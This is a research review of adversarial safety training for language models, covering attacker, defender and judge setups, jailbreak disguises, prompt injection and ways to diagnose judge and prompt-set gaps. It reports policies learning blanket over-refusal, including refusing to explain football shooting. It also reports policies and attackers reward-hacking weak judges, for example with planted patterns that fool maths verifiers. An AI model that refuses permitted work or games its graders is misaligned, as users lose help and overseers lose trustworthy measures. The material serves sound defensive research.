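The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. It earns reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or avoids a harmless one, so it learns to make each kind look like the other. The judge is a language model that picks the better of two responses. For a harmful request, the better response is the one that more successfully steers the user towards safe information on the subject.

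The researchers changed one part of the full system at a time. In one run, the attacker learned only to write in the correct format, not to make its attacks succeed. In another, the same judge model scored each response separately, and the response with the higher score won. The table gives the success rates of three sets of ready-made attacks against the defender, Qwen2.5-7B, as graded by GPT-4o.

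| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full system | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores responses separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Responses come from the newest version of the models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The weaker judge did more harm than the weaker attacker on all three sets. On WildJailbreak, the weaker judge raised attack success by 22.3 points, while the weaker attacker raised it by 8.1. The weaker and stronger judges were the same model, so its usefulness in training depended heavily on the question the researchers asked it. They chose comparisons because earlier work had found that language models are better at picking the better of two responses than at scoring responses accurately.

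The comparison only partly separates the effect of missing attacks from the effect of misjudging them. The weaker attacker still rewrote every request, so the defender practised on disguised attacks in both cases. A run without any disguises might have done much worse. The judge's grades also determine which of the attacker's prompts win, so changing the grading probably changed the prompts too. Some of the damage in that run may therefore have come from worse attacks.

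The full system sampled prompts and responses from a running average of recent versions of each model. When the researchers sampled from the newest versions instead (last row of the table), the results were worse than with either the weaker attacker or the weaker judge. They suspect that the models overreacted to recent updates. A change in training stability can therefore matter more than the prompts or the judge, so in all such comparisons, a weaker result in one run does not by itself identify its cause.

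During training, the judge that scored responses separately gave higher rewards on validation prompts than the judge in the full system, but the defender trained with it did worse on the outside tests. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as the defender exploiting its judge. They add that the two reward curves come from different judges and so do not measure the same thing.

### Several rewards for the same prompts

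Many companies place a safety classifier between the model and the user to block harmful responses. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, trained policies to work with such a filter. A classifier is most likely to err on borderline responses, so they rewarded the policy for keeping away from the border. If t is the classifier's probability that a response is unsafe, and the filter blocks everything from 0.5 upwards, the reward is

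|t − 0.5|

Ball and Haupt kept 7,880 training prompts fixed and compared four rewards. The first was a response's distance from the border between safe and harmful. An obviously harmful answer earned as much as an obviously safe one, because the filter should catch it. This makes the reward an odd measure of harmlessness. The second was the score of a general reward model, and the third was the sum of the first two. The fourth depended on the prompt. A response to an unsafe prompt earned more the more unsafe it was, in the hope that the filter would then block it more easily.

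GPT-4.1 scored the harm of what the user would see from 0 to 3, and a blocked response counted as harmless.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Distance from the border | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| General reward model | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Both added together | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Version that depends on the prompt | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

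On these prompts, the first three rewards worked almost equally well for the two Qwen models. A general reward model reduced harm about as much as a reward based on a safety classifier. The choice of judge mattered more for Gemma, which was less harmful with the classifier's reward than with the general one.

The prompt-dependent version was a judge with negative discrimination by design, because on harmful requests it gave harmful answers higher rewards. The policies changed in the direction that Rad and colleagues' theory predicts. The filter blocked 360 of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses after training, up from 88, and more harm also got past it. One response offered to help a student cheat in an exam, with a reminder that cheating is wrong.

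Ball and Haupt also varied the strength of the classifier, using the 7-billion-parameter policy and the distance reward alone. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| Classifier | Parameters | Harm before and after | Helpfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 0.19 → 0.03 | 2.72 → 2.75 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 0.46 → 0.11 | 2.99 → 2.10 |
| Granite Guardian | 125 million | 0.50 → 0.14 | 3.02 → 2.71 |

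Harm fell by 84% with the strongest classifier, 76% with the middle one and 72% with the weakest. The two weaker classifiers reduced helpfulness, much as Mu and colleagues' smaller graders had increased over-refusal. More harm remained with the weaker classifiers, but each classifier was also the filter, and a weak filter lets more harm through whatever the policy has learned. The remaining harm therefore doesn't show that the weaker classifiers trained the policy worse. The "before" figures, which all come from the same untrained policy, show how large the filter's effect is.

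Each figure comes from a single training run. The results also depended on the evaluator. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the policies trained with the distance reward, its scores confirmed that harm had fallen but showed lower helpfulness in all but the largest model.

### Harmless prompts as a missing part of the set

Mu and colleagues' first reward model lacked examples of bad refusals, so the policy trained with it learned to refuse everything. A policy can also learn this when its training prompts include no harmless requests. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, found this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason before it answers, a method they call TARS.

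In early runs, every prompt was harmful and the reward measured only safety. The reward soon stopped rising, responses became much shorter, and the model learned to refuse. It even refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football, reasoning that the instructions might lead to injury.

The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they added harmless prompts and used a general reward model to reward helpful answers to them. In the other, they kept the harmful prompts and used the general reward model to judge the responses. They also tried both together, which completed the set of four runs.

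| | Safety reward on harmful prompts | General reward model on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompts only** | Model learns to refuse, even when the request is harmless | Good balance of safety and helpfulness |
| **Harmful and harmless prompts** | Similar balance, with a wider range of settings | Similar balance |

Either remedy worked without the other, and combining them gave no clear further gain. Closing one gap can therefore make a real difference while the other stays open. Either remedy worked alone here because the policy learns the same missing lesson from both, that refusing has a downside. A better judge can't make up for a missing attack in this way, because the policy still gets no practice on that attack. The first remedy also changed more than the prompts, since the harmless requests came with their own judge.

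Kim and colleagues then raised the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% while keeping the total at 2,000. As the share rose, the model resisted more attacks but also refused more harmless requests. Adding harmless requests that sound harmful reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

Ball and Haupt also added 1,970 harmless prompts, all long questions that required reading several documents. With the reward unchanged, the harm score after training was 0.05 instead of 0.03, and helpfulness was 3.01 instead of 2.75. But the untrained model's helpfulness also differed between the two tests (2.94 and 2.72), so most of the apparent gain came from the difference between the tests.

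### The comparisons side by side

The studies seem to disagree about how a weak judge affects the policy. It mainly made the policy less useful in the experiments on grader size and classifier strength, but it left the policy more open to attack in ARES and AdvGame. Much of this difference probably comes from the kind of errors the judges made. The smaller OpenAI graders still ranked responses to harmful requests well and failed mostly on harmless ones, whereas Liang and colleagues searched for attacks that their reward model misgraded and then used those attacks to repair it.

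| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Size of the grader | Prompts and policy | Safety about constant; less over-refusal with larger graders |
| Mu and colleagues | Share of safety prompts used | Grader and policy | More prompts brought more safety and slightly more over-refusal |
| Mu and colleagues | Grader added to a helpfulness reward | Prompts and supervised fine-tuning | Responses without disallowed content: 94.5% with the grader, 89.2% without |
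| Mu and colleagues | Bad examples of refusals added to the reward data | Prompts | Policy no longer refused every harmless request |
| Liang and colleagues | New attack prompts | Original reward model | HarmBench safety rose from 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Liang and colleagues | Reward model repaired | Attack generator, though not the number of samples | HarmBench safety rose from 0.86 to 0.95 |
| Paulus and colleagues | Attacker stopped learning to succeed | Judge | WildJailbreak attack success rose from 8.5% to 16.6% |
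| Paulus and colleagues | Judge scored responses separately | Original requests and judge model | WildJailbreak attack success rose from 8.5% to 30.8% |
| Ball and Haupt | Form of the reward | Prompts and filter | Three rewards gave similar results for Qwen models; paying for harmful answers increased harm |
| Ball and Haupt | Strength of the classifier | Prompts and policy, but not the filter | Harm fell by 72% to 84%; weaker classifiers reduced helpfulness |
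| Kim and colleagues | Share of harmful prompts | Rewards and total number of prompts | More harmful prompts brought more safety and more refusals |
| Kim and colleagues | Harmless prompts, the judge of harmful prompts, or both | Model and training method | Either change prevented blanket refusal |

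## Why might widening one do little without the other?

Most of the single changes in these experiments helped, which is some evidence against Liang and colleagues' argument that repairing only the policy or only the reward model is not enough. Their argument is basically sound, but how much it matters depends on how many attack families have both gaps and whether each gap makes the other harder to close.

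### Ten attack families

A policy learns directly only about attack families that both the prompt set and the judge cover, meaning those that appear in the prompts and on which the judge's J is above zero.

Suppose attackers use ten families. The prompt set contains four of them, and the judge grades five correctly, including three of the four.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **In the prompt set** | 3 families | 1 family |
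| **Absent** | 2 families | 4 families |

Training teaches three of the ten attack families. If the developer adds the six missing families to the prompts, training teaches five, because the judge still misgrades the others. If the developer perfects the judge but keeps the old prompts, training teaches four. With both changes, it teaches all ten. Separately, the changes add two families and one, for a total of three, but together they add seven. The other four families are both missing from the original prompts and misgraded by the original judge, so training teaches them only if the developer makes both changes.

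Either change alone does little only when many attack families are both missing from the prompts and misjudged. If the judge were right on nine of the ten families, including all four in the prompt set, new prompts alone would raise the number of families taught from four to nine.

The count of families doesn't reflect the size of J. New prompts can do harm in families where J is negative, and raising a J that is already positive speeds up learning without increasing the count.

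### Adding spillover

Spillover from the attack families taught directly can protect the others. Suppose each family taught directly removes 20% of the remaining attack success in every other family. With three families taught, the other seven keep 0.8³, or 51%, of their original attack success. In the last column, a family that has lost half its attack success counts as half a protected family.

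| | Families taught directly | Families protected, with spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompts and judge | 3 | 6.4 |
| All ten in the prompts | 5 | 8.4 |
| Judge right on all ten | 4 | 7.5 |
| Both changes | 10 | 10 |

Without spillover, new prompts alone achieve 29% of what both changes achieve together, and a better judge alone achieves 14%. With spillover, these shares rise to 54% and 31%. Each change now helps families outside the overlap, so combining them adds less.

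The 20% figure is invented, and real spillover is uneven. In the CHASE experiments, it depended heavily on which attacks were in the prompt set. The average is also misleading because an attacker needs only one family that spillover has not reached.

### When the judge also trains the attacker

The example assumes that a developer can widen either kind of coverage at will. This is less true when an automated attacker supplies the prompts, because the judge that grades the policy often determines the attacker's reward too.

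Let p be the chance that an attack draws a harmful response, f the judge's false alarm rate and m its rate of missed harm. The attacker earns 1 when the judge marks the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + pJ

since J = 1 − f − m. If J is zero, the reward is the same whether or not the attack works, and if J is negative, attacks that work more often earn less. Here are three invented disguises for one harmful request.

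| Disguise | Attack works | False alarms | Missed harm | J | Attacker's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known role-play | 30% | 5% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Story with the method in dialogue | 100% | 2% | 95% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Lurid wording that draws safe but alarming answers | 0% | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Training would make the lurid wording more common and the story rarer, even though the story always works and the lurid wording never does. The policy would then get little practice on the story and plenty on the lurid requests, where the judge wrongly marks half of its safe answers as failures, which may train the policy to refuse.

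The training loop in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) shows how training can lose an attack when the classifier misses the harm it draws. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, and the HarmBench classifier judges which succeed. Suppose six of the 16 draw harmful responses, but the classifier catches only three. Those three get an advantage of +2.08 each. The three it misses get −0.48, the same as the ten failures, so the attacker learns to avoid them. If the classifier misses the harm every time, all 16 attacks get the same reward and the attacker learns nothing from them. The loop also updates the defender only when it has at least four successful pairs to train on, so attacks that the classifier never marks as successful may never reach the defender.

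### Evidence that attackers follow the grader

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI saw an attacker favor one grader over another. They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. For jailbreaks, they averaged two grades, one from OpenAI's general moderation classifier and one from a language model that answered a question written for the particular goal, such as whether the text explained in detail how to embezzle money.

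The attackers mostly learned to satisfy the moderation classifier. The three versions trained with both grades succeeded in 79% to 89% of attempts according to that classifier. According to the goal-specific grader, the simplest version succeeded in 15% and the other two in 3%. An attacker trained on the moderation grade alone succeeded in 96% of attempts according to the classifier and 0% according to the goal-specific grader. Adding the goal-specific grader had therefore made the attacks only slightly more specific. In a separate experiment on *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, the goal-specific grader was the only measure of success and this problem did not occur.

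The experiment shows that adding a grader doesn't necessarily widen the search if the attacker can get enough reward from an easier grader. The models are old, however, and the experiment doesn't show that the moderation classifier was wrong about the responses it flagged. Multiplying the grades would remove the reward for satisfying only one grader, but an attacker that rarely satisfied both would then rarely get any reward. Beutel and colleagues also warn that an attacker may get reward for finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the defender.

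In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia confirmed that a strong judge can reward attacks that did not achieve their goal. They trained an attacker against the safeguards of a financial-services application. In each round it wrote 12 attacks for each of four goals, and the language model Opus 4.8 scored the replies. The researchers picked out 274 attacks that Opus had credited even though its written explanations suggested a mismatch with the goal. One of them reviewed these attacks and found that none had achieved the goal.

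The team deliberately looked for such cases, so 274 doesn't indicate how common they are. Some of the replies may also have been unsafe, since a reply can fail to do what the attacker wanted and still break another rule. Jev, the commercial classifier that Lee and colleagues used as a judge, rejected 223 of the 274. It also rejected about a third of all the breaks that Opus recorded, so a stricter threshold may explain part of this result.

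The researchers point out that a goal that earns undeserved reward may come up again in later rounds. They tested neither this nor whether a better judge would improve the attacker, so the drift towards false alarms remains a prediction in their setting.

Some systems withhold reward from suspicious attacks. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), the attacker earns the judge's score only if its prompt stays similar enough to the original harmful request. Wallace and colleagues reject jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a change such as translation. They also reject jailbreaks that don't resemble a plausible conversation. These filters can prevent undeserved rewards, but they can't reward an attacker for harm that the judge missed.

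Graded scores can help the attacker when the judge misses harm, much as Jev's probabilities helped the policy, because the attacker can learn from even a small difference in score. Liu, Kemik and colleagues use graded scores partly to separate partial success from a clear refusal. The method fails when the judge gives the same score to a refusal and the harmful answer.

### Finding the judge's errors

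Developers usually repair a judge by training it on responses it graded wrongly, which someone has to find first. In the ten-family example, the judge misgrades five families, but only one of them is in the prompt set. A developer who checks the responses from training could find and fix that error, raising the number of families taught from three to four. Training produces no responses to attacks from the other four misgraded families, so the developer can't find those errors this way.

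An automated search has the same limit if it uses a fixed set of prompts. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Disagreement is a sign of error, so the worst cases become training examples. The search can find new kinds of response to its prompts, but it can't find errors that appear only with other prompts. It also misses errors that both reward models share.

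Liang and colleagues' system also searches for new prompts. After the repair, the share of attempts that found a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This could mean that few weaknesses remained, or that the same search could not find the rest. The search covers only single requests built from a fixed list of components, and they acknowledge that its judge may miss new or subtle harms.

Another way to get examples is to copy an existing judge's verdicts, but this can copy its errors too. Liu, Kemik and colleagues trained a small classifier, Laya, on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%. Their 274 cases show that a verdict can agree with Opus and still be wrong.

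If developers build the judge from the same attacks as the prompt set, the two will tend to cover the same families. Suppose again that the prompts cover four of ten families and the judge covers five. If the two coverages were unrelated, about two families would be in both and three in neither. If the judge instead covers all four families in the prompt set, five are in neither. The policy is safer to begin with, but it would learn nothing more from a perfect judge alone, and new prompts alone would add only one family.

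Adding prompts can still help in a way that the count of families taught does not capture. A prompt in a judge gap may teach the policy nothing, but it does elicit responses, and having people label a sample of them can reveal the judge's errors.

### Labels from the original request

A developer can also simplify the judge's task by limiting the attacker to disguising requests already known to be harmful. The disguised requests are still harmful, so the judge only has to check whether the policy refused, without having to recognise harm in the response.

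*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) partly uses this idea, with a reward much like the one in MAGIC. Its attacker rewrites 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests, and each rewrite keeps the label of its original. The defender's reward has two terms. The harm term depends on whether the classifier Qwen3Guard labels the response safe. The refusal term depends on both the request's inherited label and whether Qwen3Guard classifies the response as a refusal. If each term is worth 1 point, responses to a rewritten harmful request score as follows.

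| Response | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful answer, harm caught | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful answer, harm missed | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Safe answer that is not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer that the judge takes for a refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Even when Qwen3Guard misses the harm in an answer, that answer scores 2 points less than a refusal, so the defender still learns to refuse. The attacker's reward includes the negative of the defender's total score, so the attacker earns more when Qwen3Guard misses the harm than when the defender refuses. The attacker also earns a bonus for using neglected combinations of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, and keeps half of that bonus when the attack fails.

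In Liu and colleagues' self-play method, the attacker rewrites a request, and the rewrite inherits the original's label. If the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the label is wrong and the defender earns reward for refusing a request it should answer. The method therefore gives the attacker extra reward for preserving the original intent.

It also needs an original request, so it can't help with a kind of harm that nobody has thought to write a request for. Attacks spread over several turns are also difficult, because the harmful request may not appear in any single message. Yu and colleagues trained only on single-turn rewrites. In their tests with X-Teaming, at least one of ten multi-turn strategies still succeeded for 79.1% of harmful requests after training, down from 94.9% before.

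A judge can mistake a partial answer for a refusal. Lee and colleagues' training with WildGuard seems to have produced responses that opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. If the judge labels such a response a refusal and doesn't detect the harm, the response gets the full reward, as in the table's last row.

The method also penalises safe answers that are not refusals. In the example of the aunt and the neighbour's network, a refusal scores 2, while a scene scores 0 whether it contains no working method or one that the judge missed, so the policy would learn to refuse the story. The harmless rewrites counteract over-refusal in general, but not on requests that come from a harmful original.

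DACE still depended on its judge despite using inherited labels. After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's attack success rate on disguised WildJailbreak requests was 6.8% according to Qwen3Guard, but 25.7% according to both WildGuard and GPT-4o. Before training, the rates were 70.1% (Qwen3Guard), 86.3% (WildGuard) and 65.6% (GPT-4o), so the policy became much safer by all three measures. Some of the difference after training could come from Qwen3Guard mistaking partial answers for refusals, or from different standards of harm. For the Llama model, the rate according to GPT-4o was only 4.8%, so the large discrepancy did not occur with every model.

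The judge's errors also narrowed the range of attacks. Qwen3Guard so often marked harmless prompts about sexual content as unsafe that Yu and colleagues removed the subject from their list of harms. The attacker could still write prompts about it, but no longer earned a bonus for them.

### Testing the claim

New prompts alone can bring large gains when the existing judge already grades the new attacks correctly. The clearest case is OpenAI's work on prompt injection by Wallace and colleagues. In some of their training tasks, the defender is given a rule, such as never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker writes a message to make it break that rule. A program checks only the defender's output, not how the attacker asked, so it works on kinds of attack that nobody anticipated.

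On tasks of this sort, the team trained defenders against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could first try its attacks on the defender, and a model that kept learning along with the defender. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks from GPT-Red, its strongest automated attacker, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding. During training, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% on every held-out group and reached 89% on one. GPT-5.6 had other training at the same time, so the comparison of the three attackers is better evidence about prompts.

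DACE provides a similar comparison for jailbreaks. Without the bonus for neglected combinations, the successful attacks it stored covered about 35% of the 120 combinations, and attack success on WildJailbreak was 15.0%. With the bonus, they covered all 120, and attack success fell to 6.8%. Both versions used the same judge, but each was run only once. Qwen3Guard also scored the test, so any harm it missed in training, the test would miss too.

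A better judge alone can help when the relevant prompts are already in the set. For example, Mu and colleagues' larger graders reduced over-refusal without new prompts. Replacing one judge with another of similar quality may change little. When Yu and colleagues trained with WildGuard instead of Qwen3Guard, attack success as measured by Qwen3Guard rose from 6.8% to 7.4%, and the share of disguised harmless requests answered fell from 99.4% to 95.2%. The inherited labels may have made the choice of judge less important, or the two classifiers may cover much the same attacks.

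The best support for the overlap argument is a run in which Mu and colleagues used only a helpfulness reward. Training on safety prompts did not make the policy safer because the judge could not grade the responses. None of these experiments compared closing each gap separately with closing both for an attack family that had both gaps, so we don't know how large the combined effect is in real training.

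## How can a developer tell which gap caused a failure?

A developer can run the missing comparison for a single attack family, because it has the prompts, the stored training responses and the judge. It starts with a disguised request that a finished model has answered harmfully.

### From one attack to a cause

1. Reproduce the failure. Write many requests with the same disguise, sample the model's responses and have people label them. This gives the harmful share for the whole family.
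2. Search the prompt set for the family. A search for keywords will miss most disguises, so a language model should classify each prompt by how it frames the request. For the prompts it finds, count the groups of responses in which the grades differed, because the others taught the policy nothing.
3. Have people regrade a random sample of the stored training responses to those prompts, without seeing the judge's grades. Flagged responses alone, like those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, are not enough. If the family is absent, sample new responses from the starting model and from checkpoints saved during training, and run the training judge on them.
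4. Compute J for the family, separately for early and late responses, because the policy's style changes during training.
5. Retrain from the same starting model four times: with nothing changed, with only the prompts changed, with only the judge changed, and with both changed.

The first four steps identify a suspected cause, and the fifth tests it. An attack family can have a J near zero and still do no harm, because training on other families may protect the policy. Liang and colleagues sorted their attacks without searching the prompt set, which is the second step.

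If an automated attacker wrote the prompts, the developer should save them and reuse them in the judge-only run. Otherwise a new judge would also change which attacks the attacker learns to write.

| What removes the failure | What it implies |
|---|---|
| New prompts alone | Prompt gap |
| Better judge alone | Judge gap |
| Only both together | Both gaps |
| Either one alone | Each change can make up for the other, for example through spillover |
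| No change at all | The original failure was partly chance, since an identical run avoided it |
| None of the four runs | Probably neither gap, if the new prompts and judge really cover the family |

In the last case, the developer can check the causes that involve neither gap. They can test the model saved right after reinforcement learning to see whether later training caused the failure, and compare total rewards to see whether helpfulness outweighed safety. If the policy refuses when it sees the plain request beside the disguised one, it had failed to recognise the disguised request. The stored responses show whether the policy wrote enough safe answers for training to reinforce.

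### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. The attack is the story about the aunt and the neighbour's network. The finished model gives a working method in 40% of its responses to 200 such requests.

The developer finds 600 such stories among 50,000 safety prompts, so this family of attacks was not missing. Reviewers then label one stored response to each of 400 story prompts and 400 blunt requests.

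| | Safe responses passed | Harmful responses passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 285 of 300 | 90 of 100 | 0.05 |
| Blunt requests | 291 of 300 | 7 of 100 | 0.90 |

With samples of this size, a J of 0.05 has a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.11, so the judge may not be able to tell safe stories from harmful ones at all. The stories make up only 1.2% of the prompts, so with a J of 0.90 on the rest, the average J is still 0.89.

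The developer retrains the model four times and has people grade its responses to the 200 story requests. The table gives the harmful share.

| | Old judge | Repaired judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 38% | 9% |
| 2,000 more stories | 36% | 7% |

The repaired judge lowers the harmful share by 29 points, while the additional stories lower it by two, a change well within chance for 200 responses. The failure therefore came from a judge gap. Before accepting the repair, the developer should check that the model still answers innocent stories and repeat each run with other random seeds.

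If the search had found no stories and J on new responses had been 0.85, the developer would expect most of the improvement to come from the new prompts instead.

### Why a judge gap is harder to see

Testing the model on an attack from outside the prompt set reveals a prompt gap, provided the test's grader works. The same test can miss a judge gap if the developer scores it with the training judge. The measured attack success rate is then f + pJ, as in the formula for the automated attacker's reward, where f is the judge's false alarm rate and p is the true harmful share. In the worked case, f and J are both 0.05, so the measured rate would be 7% when the true share is 40% and 5% when it is zero.

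A different judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between two judges' errors on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

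Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of a panel. A formula from survey statistics, the Kish design effect, converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.42, this gives 2.1 independent votes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine frontier judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging how agents use software tools, a panel of six judges did no better than its best member because the judges failed on the same cases.

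These correlations come mostly from tasks other than jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that every pair of judges it tested agreed more than chance, but only moderately. A model's score therefore depends on which judge the tester picks, and judges can also agree on a wrong verdict.

Because the correlation between frontier and open-weight judges is low, a developer could use one kind for training and the other for testing. The open-weight judges were less accurate, though, so people would have to settle the disagreements. People would also need to label a random sample of the cases where the judges agree, because comparing judges can't reveal an error they all make.

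The test judge should preferably not be related to the policy either. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or model family, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given.

### When the training judge reports progress

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) showed what a developer sees when the training judge is the only grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, each with a checklist of what a good answer contains. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others used the stronger gpt-oss-120b, with everything else the same. Three frontier models not used in training graded the same responses against the same checklists.

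The grades GPT-4o-mini gave rose until the end or nearly the end of training, while the panel's grades levelled off. At regular checkpoints, the researchers looked at the checklist items that had just begun to earn the policy credit. The share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

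Results on an outside medical benchmark matched the panel's. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

The panel may share errors with the training judges, in which case it rejected too little of the new credit. Errors in the checklists are harder to detect with the panel. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, graders who used the checklists preferred it to the original, while graders without them preferred the original. The checklists rewarded completeness, but the trained model's answers had become less accurate and less concise.

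Reviewers who regrade responses for harm should therefore not rely only on the judge's instructions. If those instructions exempt fiction, a reviewer who applies them will pass the aunt's recipe and miss the judge gap.

### Checking the judge on the right responses

High judge accuracy doesn't rule out a judge gap, because measured accuracy depends on which responses the developer checked. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical checklist items. That figure covers all items in responses from the untrained policy, so it can't be compared directly with the 65% of new credit that the panel rejected late in training. But a developer who saw only that figure would have had little reason to expect the policy to learn to earn credit that the panel would reject.

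Agreement can also fall when a judge scores cases it wasn't tuned on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that scored code quality from 1 to 5. After the judge was tuned on 15 code directories, its scores matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, it matched 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the 39 directories outside the tuning set. Some of the drop may come from the reference scores themselves, since engineers scored the 15 directories and a language model tuned to imitate the engineers scored the other 39.

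Wahi also saw an automatic optimizer exploit a judge's preference for certain words by rewriting an agent's instructions so that its explanations used them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects in documents. Because the optimizer edited instructions rather than training a model, this shows how easily a search can find a judge's weakness but doesn't show how often reinforcement learning would find it.

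*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked the judge used in safety training. The method trains models that reason before answering, with GPT-4o as the judge. Human annotators independently scored held-out responses on the four qualities that GPT-4o had graded. The table shows how closely their scores agreed with GPT-4o's.

| What GPT-4o graded | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
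| Safety of the reasoning | 90% | 0.80 |
| Safety of the answer | 94% | 0.87 |
| Consistency between the two | 91% | 0.78 |
| Helpfulness | 93% | 0.84 |

These are good results for a judge of harm, but they are averages over all attacks, so there could still be a judge gap for one family of attacks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not rule out systematic bias.

The team also checked Llama Guard, which scored most of the safety tests. It agreed with human labels on 89.33% of the original model's responses and 99.04% of the trained model's. People labelled all the sampled responses from the trained model safe, which is a good sign for the model but leaves J undefined, because J can't be calculated without harmful responses. The 99.04% means that Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 1% of safe responses. It doesn't measure how many harmful responses Llama Guard would miss. To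 measure that, a developer needs harmful responses from earlier checkpoints or from stronger attacks.

*SAVeR²* also includes a retraining run that changed only the judge, replacing GPT-4o with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o. The policy trained with Qwen still responded safely to 97.0% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 98.4% for the policy trained with GPT-4o and 53.2% before training. Under the procedure, the small difference between the two policies suggests that the weaker judge's additional errors caused few of the remaining failures that Llama Guard could detect.

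### Predicting which error a policy will exploit

A developer would rather find a judge gap before training than after. Zhang found that auditing programming tests before training predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit first.

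They studied judges that compare a policy's answer to a maths problem with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers collected 14 patterns of this kind. For each, they measured how often the judge accepted it on 471 problems and how often the starting policy produced it in 4,000 responses. The product gives the pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded uses in one training step:

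exposure = responses per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore trained the policy to produce all 14 in a short round of fine-tuning. Each pattern appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated the rates between runs.

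The experiment had 36 main runs, each with 300 steps of 256 responses. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, easy or hard problems, and three random seeds. Another nine tested three other judges on hard problems, and three control runs had no planted patterns. A run counted as exploited if the rate of wrong answers that used a pattern and passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

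The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure identified the pattern the policy exploited first. The last column covers the 24 runs with the first four judges and gives the chance that the measure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure taken before training | First pattern named correctly | Ranking score |
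|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces it | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | Same for every pattern | 0.379 |

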